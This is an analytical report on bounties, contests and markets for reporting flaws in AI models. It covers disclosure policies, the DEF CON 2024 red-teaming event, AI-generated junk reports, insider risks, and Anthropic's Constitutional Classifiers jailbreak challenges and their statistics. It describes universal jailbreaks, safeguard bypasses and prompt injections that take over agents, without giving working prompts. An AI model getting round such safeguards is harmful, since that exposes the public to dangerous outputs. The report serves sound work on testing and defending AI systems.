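Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that expose data or threaten their own intellectual property. In explaining why they excluded a type of AI flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four cited low risk. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem. Most companies may therefore exclude these flaws less because models are hard to fix than because they don't consider a bad answer a security flaw.

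Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that most concerned content safety, which the policies often exclude. Companies also tended to clarify their policies only after researchers and real incidents had drawn attention to a problem.

Even a company that accepts AI reports may leave the finder unsure about publication. Only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. 65% of the AI policies made some commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others.

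The counts for individual flaws are small, and ten companies ran private programs whose scope outsiders couldn't see. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty and Anthropic opened its program for cyber jailbreaks. The study is better evidence about how companies classify flaws than about which programs are open today.

Developers don't always answer reports sent to their contact addresses. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and found no way to describe a method of attack. Anthropic's software bounty policy does list an email address for reporting jailbreaks, though Anthropic promises those reporters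 neither payment nor permission to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far in claiming that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak.

### Legal protection for testers

A company might ignore a report because acknowledging it creates a legal record, or because the company is understaffed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help people who sue the developer for negligence. A law could reduce this legal risk by giving developers some credit in court for investigating reports promptly.

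People who look for flaws in AI models face legal risks because trying to obtain harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of company policies that mentioned AI promised good-faith testers a safe harbor, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Companies that mention AI also write more complete policies in general, so their attention to AI may not be why they offer this protection.

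Developers' promises not to take legal action against people who look for flaws are often narrow. Anthropic makes this promise to people who follow its software bounty rules in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so, and it does not promise to leave their accounts open. People who test for jailbreaks may not qualify, since the program excludes jailbreaks. A developer that accepts jailbreak reports by email could easily fix this by extending the same promise to the people who send them.

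Some evidence is illegal whatever the developer promises. If an image model produces sexual images of children, possessing or sending the proof may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave any guidance on this. Before finders start, a program needs to tell them to stop and contact the proper authorities if they find such images, instead of collecting examples.

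### Getting one report to every affected developer

Finders who want to warn several companies usually have to fill in a separate form for each. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Of the 12 systems they surveyed, eight coordinated with other organizations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three let finders remain anonymous. Only CERT and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, though organizations that receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

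Their proposed solution, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It works as follows:

1. The finder answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
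2. The form uses the answers to choose further questions. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. Reports involving child sexual abuse material go no further, and the finder receives guidance on which authorities to contact.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other computer systems can read. The finder can download it without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server.
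4. If the finder wants to send it, the software suggests developers, security agencies and databases that cover the affected model. The finder chooses among them.

FLARE-AI became available in July 2026 and can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center. Security researchers tested early versions using real flaws they had found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions. But there is no evidence yet that it increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes, and developers don't have to respond to reports. It also can't help a finder whose confidentiality agreement forbids sharing the flaw.

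Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, sending it to 20 people gives an 18% chance that at least one will. Finders could reduce the risk by giving the full method only to affected developers and a trusted coordinator, and sending public databases a summary. Longpre and colleagues warn that attackers may target any collection of unfixed flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

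The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about flaws privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use this channel. They also propose a permanent clearinghouse that would check finders' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard, and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would jointly fund the rewards. After an agreed delay, the clearinghouse would help finders publish their findings and would release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

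CNAS would give much of this work to two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and authorize publication. They would have access to classified threat information, and developers would find them hard to ignore. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful flaw secret. Finders might also hesitate to send their work to a government, especially a foreign one. An independent clearinghouse that has to notify the government would avoid some of this distrust.

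In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute consider how far software practices can apply to AI. They discuss both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programs for "safeguard bypasses," a term that includes jailbreaks. Professional Security reports that their advice draws on the institute's experience judging Gray Swan's agent challenge. They warn that triage could be expensive and that developers need good basic security before starting a program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

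They asked researchers, among other things, how open these programs should be and which incentives would suit them. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes their suggestion that a hybrid "may provide the best of both worlds." Anyone could take part, and trusted testers would get extra access.

Separating trusted testers from everyone else could settle many arguments about confidentiality. Trusted testers would sign an agreement covering the unreleased systems and private information that the developer shows them. Everyone else would agree only to keep dangerous details private and to delay publication until a set date. Both groups could warn other affected developers immediately through a secure channel.

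## Gaming by finders, insiders and sponsors

A good reporting channel also carries worthless reports, and every payment rule lets somebody earn money without making a model safer. The three designs have different weak points:

| Who games the rules, and how | Weakest design | A rule that counters it | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finders split one flaw into many reports | Bounty | Pay more for a general finding than for its parts | Judges have to decide what counts as general |
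| Finders satisfy an automated judge without showing real harm | Contest | Have people check a random sample before paying | Winners wait for their money |
| Finders use several accounts | Contest | Verify identities | Finders lose their anonymity |
| Finders send mass-produced reports | Bounty | Require deposits or limit newcomers' reports | Some good newcomers stay away |
| Insiders leak or plant flaws | Bounty | Bar staff and their associates, and record who knew of each flaw | Staff share less with colleagues |
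| Insiders trade on flaws | Subsidized market | Verify traders and bar insiders | Fewer people trade |
| Sponsors narrow the scope or downgrade reports | Bounty, or a market in which the sponsor is also the referee | Fix the terms in advance and let an outsider judge | Fees, and less control for the sponsor |

### The 2024 DEF CON event

In August 2024, the organizers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, had to rewrite their payment rules after one day. The event tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), who helped run the event, report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants prepared 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

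The organizers published a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims ambitious. They paid for evidence that the card needed correcting. They called this a bounty, and it paid a set price per report, as a bounty does, but it also had a deadline and a spending cap.

Many participants submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer. The judges at first rejected these, because one failure reveals little about a system whose responses are partly random. *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, by AI Village, the volunteer group that hosted the event, points out that a model that behaves well 99% of the time fails on average once in 100 attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, anyone could find a failure in about 17 minutes on average.

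After half a day of judging, the organizers raised the main reward tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 reward for a single prompt that contradicted the card. They rejudged all the earlier reports under the new terms and paid more than 20 of the $50 rewards. Most went to jailbreaks, which participants could produce in bulk, so the organizers stopped paying $50 for those. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if the finder showed that the card had to change.

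While both rewards were open to jailbreaks, finders could earn more by splitting a flaw into separate submissions than by investigating it. Someone with 20 prompts that exposed the same weakness could earn $1,000 by sending them separately but only $500 by combining them into one argument.

The change frustrated a participant McGregor and colleagues call "the security engineer," who had relied heavily on jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he won two $500 rewards for more systematic findings and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments and would not have done the better work without the stricter rule. They recommend keeping small payments but limiting them.

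The stricter rule required statistical evidence. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To contradict this, a finder had to show a lower refusal rate for some definable kind of question. If the true rate is 95%, the chance of four or more failures in 20 independent questions is only 1.6%, so four failures are good evidence against the card's claim. But someone who tries 100 different sets of 20 questions has an 80% chance of seeing at least one such result by luck, and could submit only that set. The organizers guarded against this by recording every prompt and answer.

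The winner of the prize for best single submission, a researcher at CSET, also began with a jailbreak. In an account that CSET published, the winner describes being confused by the second day's rules, asking an organizer to explain them and concluding that the real target was the model card. The card didn't mention legal advice, and the winner remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by relying on ChatGPT. The winning report showed that OLMo gave legal advice, got the law wrong and described laws that did not exist. The first version contained eight prompts, with statistics on each. The judges replied that it was close to earning the larger reward but needed 20 prompts, so the winner wrote 12 more.

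The organizers then added a warning to the card. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make similar accidents much less likely among responsible users, but that depends on people reading the card, and the event did not measure whether they do. The finding was unsurprising in 2024, but it was valuable because it covered a whole class of uses, which none of the $50 prompts did.

### Fooling a judge and multiplying accounts

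The DEF CON judges could talk to participants in person, but a large contest needs automated judges, and finders can learn which answers score well. For instance, an answer might contain all the expected technical terms and still be useless to a criminal. At DEF CON, automated scores that did not draw on human judgment proved "more confusing than useful."

Gray Swan lets finders appeal its automated verdicts, which corrects those that are too strict. Finders have no reason to appeal when a worthless answer passes, so the organizer has to look for those cases. Checking a random 2% of the 62,000 successes in the spring 2025 contest would take about 207 hours at ten minutes each. A finder with 100 false successes would have an 87% chance of at least one being sampled, and the organizer could disqualify anyone it caught. This would discourage large-scale cheating but miss most people who cheated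 once or twice.

Extra accounts are useful wherever the rules limit what one person can earn. Gray Swan offered $100 to each of the first 50 successful newcomers, so one person with 50 convincing identities could have collected $5,000. In a market that uses Hanson's formula, the cost of a purchase depends only on the total number of contracts, so a trader gains nothing by dividing it among accounts. But extra accounts would defeat a limit on how much each person can trade without evidence. If the limit were 1,000 contracts, a finder who wanted 51,400 would need 52 accounts.

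### Reports that cost a dollar to write

Suppose a bounty pays $500 and a report has a 2% chance of acceptance. Each report is then worth $10 on average to its sender. That doesn't justify spending $50 worth of time on one, but a language model can write it for $1 of computing. If checking a report costs $40, the sponsor spends an average of $2,000 to find each valid one, four times the reward.

More generally, if the reward is R, a report costs k to write and its chance of acceptance is p, sending it pays when

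p > k / R

and if each check costs c, the sponsor's checking bill for one valid report is c / p. With a $500 reward and a $1 report, anything with more than a 0.2% chance is worth sending, and finding a valid report among the least promising of these costs $20,000. Doubling the reward lowers the threshold to 0.1%. A sponsor that raises its rewards to attract experts therefore also attracts worse reports, unless something else makes them expensive to send.

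The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had this problem with far fewer reports than a large company receives. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project's bounty had uncovered 81 genuine security problems since 2019 and paid over $90,000. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, and about 20% were what he called AI slop. At two reports a week, that is two or three real flaws in six months. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It explained, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty creates "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith."

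The share of valid reports was already low before AI. Sophos, a security company, says AI has made a long-standing problem dramatically worse. In 2025, about 420 people took part in its program, and it paid $59,400 for about 52 reports.

Valid reports can also overwhelm a program, and better triage does not help with that. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source software, paused its payouts in spring 2026. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne explained that AI had helped people find flaws faster than projects could fix them.

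### What GitHub and Google changed

In July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced fixed rewards for its public bounty and a permanent, invitation-only "VIP" program with higher ones. They apply to reports made from July 27:

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding had previously earned from $20,000 to more than $30,000. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they build one. A finder needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low to qualify for the VIP program.

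GitHub had already begun requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. It doesn't object to finders using AI, and uses AI in its own security work, but it expects a person to check the output before sending it.

If finders responded to this pay cut as Google's did to its 2024 increase, halving the rewards would reduce the number of reports by only about 10%, but GitHub would lose about two thirds of the best ones. The two-thirds estimate is very uncertain, and the VIP program exists to keep the people who write those reports. Still, a lower reward is a poor filter for reports that cost $1 to produce, and the limit of four reports is probably a better one. The entry rule also gives newcomers a reason to split findings, since seven minor reports earn only $1,750 but qualify them for a program that pays four times as much for the next one.

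Google went further with its open-source bounty, which has paid $100 to $31,337 for flaws in software such as the programming language Go. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

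The pause does not apply to reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Flaws in Google's AI products go to a separate program. Google also encourages finders to try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to the code instead of reports of problems.

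Google had first asked for better evidence. In March it warned of a surge in AI-written reports, some describing bugs that did not exist, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Its new rules, quoted by CSO Online (2026), required proof for some tiers, such as a reproduction in Google's automated testing system or a fix that the project had accepted. The pause came about six months later, so the rules evidently did not reduce the number of these reports enough.

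Reports about AI models can be easier or harder to check than reports of software bugs. A sponsor can rerun a reported jailbreak automatically. If this lowers the cost of checking a report from $40 to $1, the cost of finding a valid one at a 2% acceptance rate falls from $2,000 to $50. But a person has to read the whole session to check a report that an agent behaved deceptively, and language models can invent plausible accounts of deception for very little money. They can also produce jailbreaks that work, which gives the sponsor the same problem as the Internet Bug Bounty.

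### Deposits, records, invitations and paid reviewers

Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests that finders put down about $100 with each report and get it back if the report was at all earnest, even if it was mistaken. If D is a deposit that the finder loses when the sponsor rejects the report, sending the report pays only when

pR − (1 − p)D > k

For the $1 report with a 2% chance of earning $500, a $10 deposit is enough to make sending it unprofitable on average. A $100 deposit could also drive away honest people. Someone with a 20% chance of earning the $500, who puts in $50 worth of time, would expect to gain $50 without the deposit and lose $30 with it. Generous refunds for earnest reports solve this, but the sponsor and the finder may then disagree about which reports were earnest. Cohen's fallback is a plain fee. The sponsor should not keep forfeited deposits,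 because it would then earn money by rejecting reports. It could give them to a charity that both sides accept.

Unlike a reputation system, which needs a history, a deposit works from a person's first report. McGregor and colleagues favor reputation systems, partly because they found participants whose claims did not match their own data, and a commercial program could bar such people. Bugcrowd's system, which gives people with good records access to more programs, also motivated some of the DEF CON participants. Reputation systems disadvantage newcomers and anyone who misreads an unclear scope. GitHub warns that closing a report as "Not Applicable" may lower the finder's standing on HackerOne. Like penalties for duplicates, this penalty is harder to justify for AI models, because finders often can't tell how the sponsor will classify a model's behavior.

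Limiting a program to invited participants stops mass-produced reports altogether. It also gives the sponsor more power, because participants who depend on the next invitation have a reason to accept an unfair decision. An invitation-only program therefore needs an independent appeals process even more than a public program does.

The sponsor could instead pay outsiders to check reports. Suppose reviewers earn $20 for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If 2% of reports are valid, a reviewer who rejects everything unread averages $19.60 a report, and one who judges every report correctly earns $20. Few reviewers would read carefully for an extra 40 cents a report. The sponsor could add old reports that it knows to be valid until half the pile is valid. Rejecting everything would then average $10 a report, but reviewers would have almost twice as many reports to read.

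Software can do some of this checking. HackerOne has introduced AI agents that validate reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against dismissing AI-written reports because many have recently improved. For jailbreaks, rerunning each one automatically and requiring a small refundable deposit seems best. The deposit would cost an honest newcomer almost nothing, and the sponsor could waive it for people with good records. For misbehavior reports, which will still need human reviewers, it makes more sense to limit how many each newcomer can send.

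### Insiders who leak, plant or trade

An employee who knows about an unfixed universal jailbreak could pass it to a friend, who could collect up to $50,000 from OpenAI's biology bounty. A developer can refuse to pay for flaws it already knows about, but that rule also lets it reject an honest report by falsely claiming it already knew. One solution is for the developer to give a referee a sealed, dated list of known flaws before the program opens and update it regularly. The referee can then check the developer's claim without revealing the list. An engineer who deliberately leaves a weakness in place is harder to catch, because the weakness looks like any other flaw.

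A market makes this easier for insiders, because they don't need a friend to submit the report. The documented cases at AI companies concern products and company news, not flaws in models. In early 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. The article, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, also describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

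Patterns like this don't prove that anybody had inside information, because the analysis picked out accounts for being new and making large, successful bets. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that four accounts made over $13,000 betting on the release date of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the same doubt applies to them. OpenAI's decision to fire somebody is much stronger evidence of insider trading.

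On May 27, 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used Google's confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The bets apparently concerned Google's rankings of popular searches. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. The engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* repeats outside observers' claim that the same account had earlier made over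 $150,000 on the launch of Gemini 3.0.

Some people welcome insiders because their trades make prices more accurate. Gizmodo notes that prediction market operators initially took this view. Whether the argument holds for markets on AI flaws depends on who sponsors them. A developer that funds one would be paying its own staff for information it already has. A government might gladly pay to learn that a developer is hiding a dangerous flaw, but the market would give it only a price. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would also get it the details. In either case, insiders give honest traders another reason to stay away. An insider can also influence the outcome, for example by delaying a fix until a contract has paid out.

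Penalties have to be large to prevent this. The prediction market Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades on his employer's videos (Fortune, 2026). In the earlier example of a market in universal jailbreaks, a trader who knew of one could make $22,500. If insiders who get caught lose that profit and pay $20,000, trading is profitable on average unless their chance of getting caught is above 53%. Losing a well-paid job or going to prison is a much stronger deterrent, but only if the market's operator knows who the traders are. A flaw market should therefore verify identities and bar the developer's staff, its contractors and anyone testing the model under a confidentiality agreement, even though this last group includes many of the people who know most about the model.

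### Sponsors who avoid paying

A sponsor can lower its bill by excluding flaws from the bounty's scope. GitHub holds users responsible when they give an AI tool material that contains a prompt injection, because "the user decided to trust that content." OpenAI's public bounty, by contrast, pays for some attacks in which planted text takes over an agent. GitHub's position is sensible for a program that someone chooses to download and run, but weaker for an AI agent whose job includes reading text from strangers.

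According to SecurityWeek, Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them. Such exclusions may deprive the developer of useful reports, but finders can at least see what is excluded before starting work.

Downgrading a report afterward is worse, because the finder has already done the work and the sponsor has already learned about the flaw. Even a published rule can have much the same effect. If a low-risk report leads GitHub to improve its code or documentation, the finder now receives merchandise instead of money. At DEF CON, a report that changed the documentation earned $500. The judges paid that amount for the winning report, although they could have withheld it because another document, which participants had not seen, already warned against using OLMo for legal advice.

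A guaranteed prize pool removes the sponsor's incentive to downgrade findings, because money that one finder loses goes to another. The DEF CON event did not guarantee its pool, and $2,600 remained unspent.

A market can make the problem worse. In the same jailbreak example, the sponsor loses about $6,400 if the referee accepts the finder's demonstration. If the referee rejects it and nobody else succeeds in time, the sponsor gains about $23,000, most of it the finder's own money. A sponsor who was also the referee would be nearly $30,000 better off rejecting a valid jailbreak, so no finder should trade in such a market.

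Bounties also need an outside check. At DEF CON, volunteers took the participants' side, discussed their reports with the judges and helped them add what was missing. A bounty that rejects thousands of reports a month could not give everyone this much help, but it could let finders pay $100 to have an independent expert review a rejection. If the expert agreed with the finder, the sponsor would refund the $100 and pay for both the review and the reward.

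## What an unclaimed prize shows

A sponsor whose top prize goes unclaimed can cite that as evidence that its model is safe. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it cited an external bounty that had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work, SecurityWeek reported. Three days later the US government acted on a report of a much narrower jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, private organizations and the American and British governments. Both findings can be true, because a prize for universal jailbreaks doesn't test for narrow ones.

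Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually and wanted to make one "very expensive to produce." An unclaimed prize suggests that Anthropic succeeded, but less strongly than it may seem.

### What the size of the prize rules out

Suppose a finder has a chance p of winning a reward R, would need h hours, and values an hour at w. Searching pays when

pR > wh

At $200 an hour, a $25,000 reward covers 125 hours of work if success is certain, and 25 hours if the chance of success is one in five. If nobody claims the reward, eligible people who knew about it may have expected the search to take more work than the reward would cover. They may also have tried and failed, or somebody may have found a jailbreak and not reported it.

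An attacker may value a jailbreak far more than the sponsor does. At the same one-in-five odds, an attacker who valued one at $1 million would be willing to search for 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that its bounty may stop working if universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays. The company therefore has contractors watch black markets for jailbreaks on sale.

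How reassuring an unclaimed prize is also depends on how likely someone would have been to claim it if the model were weak. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a skilled person could break the model within 100 hours. If the program would expose such a weakness nine times out of ten, an unclaimed prize should lower that estimate to 9%. If the program would expose it one time in five, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

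### What repeated failure rules out

Statisticians have a shortcut for tests that produce no successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If 300,000 attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. But at a rate of 1 in 100,000, an attacker who automated 100,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

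The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but one person's attempts are not. Someone who tries 500 variations of a bad idea learns little more than that the idea is bad, while someone with a good idea improves it with each failure, so their later attempts are much more likely to succeed than their early ones. Counting each person as one attempt is safer, although different people may follow the same advice. If 183 people fail, the formula then puts the success rate at no more than 1.6% per person, which means that as many as 16 of 1,000 attackers with similar skill and patience might succeed.

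Attackers may not resemble paid finders. Many are less skilled than the people a sponsor invites, but others have more money, more time or better tools, and the most capable attackers matter most.

### Anthropic's first two tests

Anthropic has published enough about its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous conversations, to show how informative an unclaimed prize was in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first invited bounty, which tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked at least three times.

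Participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate comes from usage logs, adjusted with the hours that participants reported, and may be too high. Nobody won the top reward of $15,000. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave, although nine contained such answers to more than six.

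Several facts make this result less impressive. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it harder to break but too restrictive to release. Participants averaged about 26 hours each, and Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour, including almost $3,000 for surveys about their hours. Participants got full credit for a question if the answer had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had no reason to try for more.

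One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an error in how it had deployed the system, and Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifiers themselves had not failed. That distinction would not matter to an attacker, and Anthropic has since said that it recognizes such failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. The paid successes are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading and gave less useful answers than their scores implied.

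The second test was a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025. It used a later version of the classifiers, designed to block information about chemical weapons, again on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. There was no cash prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

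Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team, succeeded on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000, which included added prizes for the two who had not won the original ones.

If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported $30,000 in unclaimed prizes and, assuming that people chatted at a steady rate, about 214,000 chats without a complete success. The formula would then have put the success rate below 1 in 71,000, which implies at most about 1.2 successes in the remaining 86,000 chats, but there were four. The finders had been learning, and perhaps the money had made them try harder.

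The challenge shows how little the first result ruled out, though it does not show that the result was wrong, because the two tests covered different versions. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. According to Anthropic, even the fastest of the four winners needed an estimated 33 hours, which is longer than the average participant in the first bounty had worked.

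The challenge favored finders in some ways. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But the grader returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Most people tried again, and Anthropic later regraded the work of the two who had stopped one question short. Without that check, a faulty grader could have left a prize unclaimed.

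### The later versions

Cunningham and colleagues report on four more versions. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
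| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, with a cheap filter first | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty; outside experts found some |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The third row gives the clearest reason not to rely on an unclaimed prize. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside it found several, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and do not report whether the same experts tried the production version.

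"No universal jailbreak" also means slightly different things in different rows. In the first two, a universal jailbreak had to elicit at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives on every question. For the two-stage version, the paper reports only that no jailbreak in the bounty matched an unguarded model's level of detail on every question, which is a harder standard to meet.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post for a general audience, describes the production version as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered." The test behind this claim involved about 1,736 hours of work and 198,000 attempts, less than a third as many attempts as the test in the first row. If the production version were as weak as the older system in that row, a test of this size would be expected to find 1.1 universal jailbreaks. It would find none about 32% of the time,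 and no more than one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, so the real evidence of improvement is even weaker.

Finding the one vulnerability took 30 hours, which adds little evidence that this version is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum discovery time of the four versions. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

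The table as a whole is better evidence of progress. The three newer versions together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the oldest. The production version also refused only 0.05% of real traffic, compared with about 44% for the first prototype, so it did not get its result by refusing large numbers of ordinary users. But Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards before testing the last two versions, and began paying less for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions. Finders may have reported fewer of these as a result, which would lower the count of high-risk vulnerabilities even if the classifiers had not improved.

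If universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 were found at the rate in the 2025 challenge, 1,000 hours of searching would still fail to find one about 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because the Fable 5 finders may have been more skilled, and Fable 5's safeguards cover cyberattacks as well as weapons. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment is more informative than the unclaimed reward, but it would be more useful with a figure for how long they tried.

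### What each design measures

An unclaimed bounty gives a lower bound on the cost of breaking a model, but only for people who could enter. The sponsor can tighten the bound by raising the reward until somebody claims it, as Schechter proposed for software bugs. If a reward goes unclaimed for three months at $25,000 and is claimed a week after it rises to $50,000, that finder's cost was probably between the two amounts. But the finder may already have had the jailbreak and waited for a higher reward.

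A contest measures how often attacks succeed. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Such success rates are useful for comparing models that the same people attacked under the same rules, but they are a poor estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. They average over easy and hard targets, and over people who learn at very different speeds.

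Suppose a market contract pays $1 if someone finds a universal jailbreak by June 30, and it trades at 10 cents. Traders put the chance at about 10%, but that may be because they think the model is strong or because they expect nobody to look. A sponsor could separate these explanations by specifying the effort in the contract. For example, the contract could pay if a funded team finds a universal jailbreak within 1,000 hours, and refund everyone if the team never does the work. The price would then estimate the chance that a known amount of effort breaks the model, though the estimate would mean little if hardly anyone traded.

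### Reporting the cost of a break

Rehse and colleagues want to measure the effort it takes to make a model fail, in money or skill, and report how likely failure is at each level of effort. A regulator could then decide what risk is acceptable, as it does for other products. On this view, "nobody won" is incomplete as a result, and a fuller one might be that 5% of experienced finders broke the model within 20 hours and 30% within 100.

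It is not obvious whose hours to count when measuring effort. The four winners of Anthropic's 2025 challenge took 50 hours on average. From this, Anthropic calculated that its maximum reward at the time, $26,000, was worth $520 an hour to a skilled finder. But the average leaves out everybody who failed. If all 3,700 hours participants spent are counted toward the one universal jailbreak found, the same reward comes to about $7 an hour.

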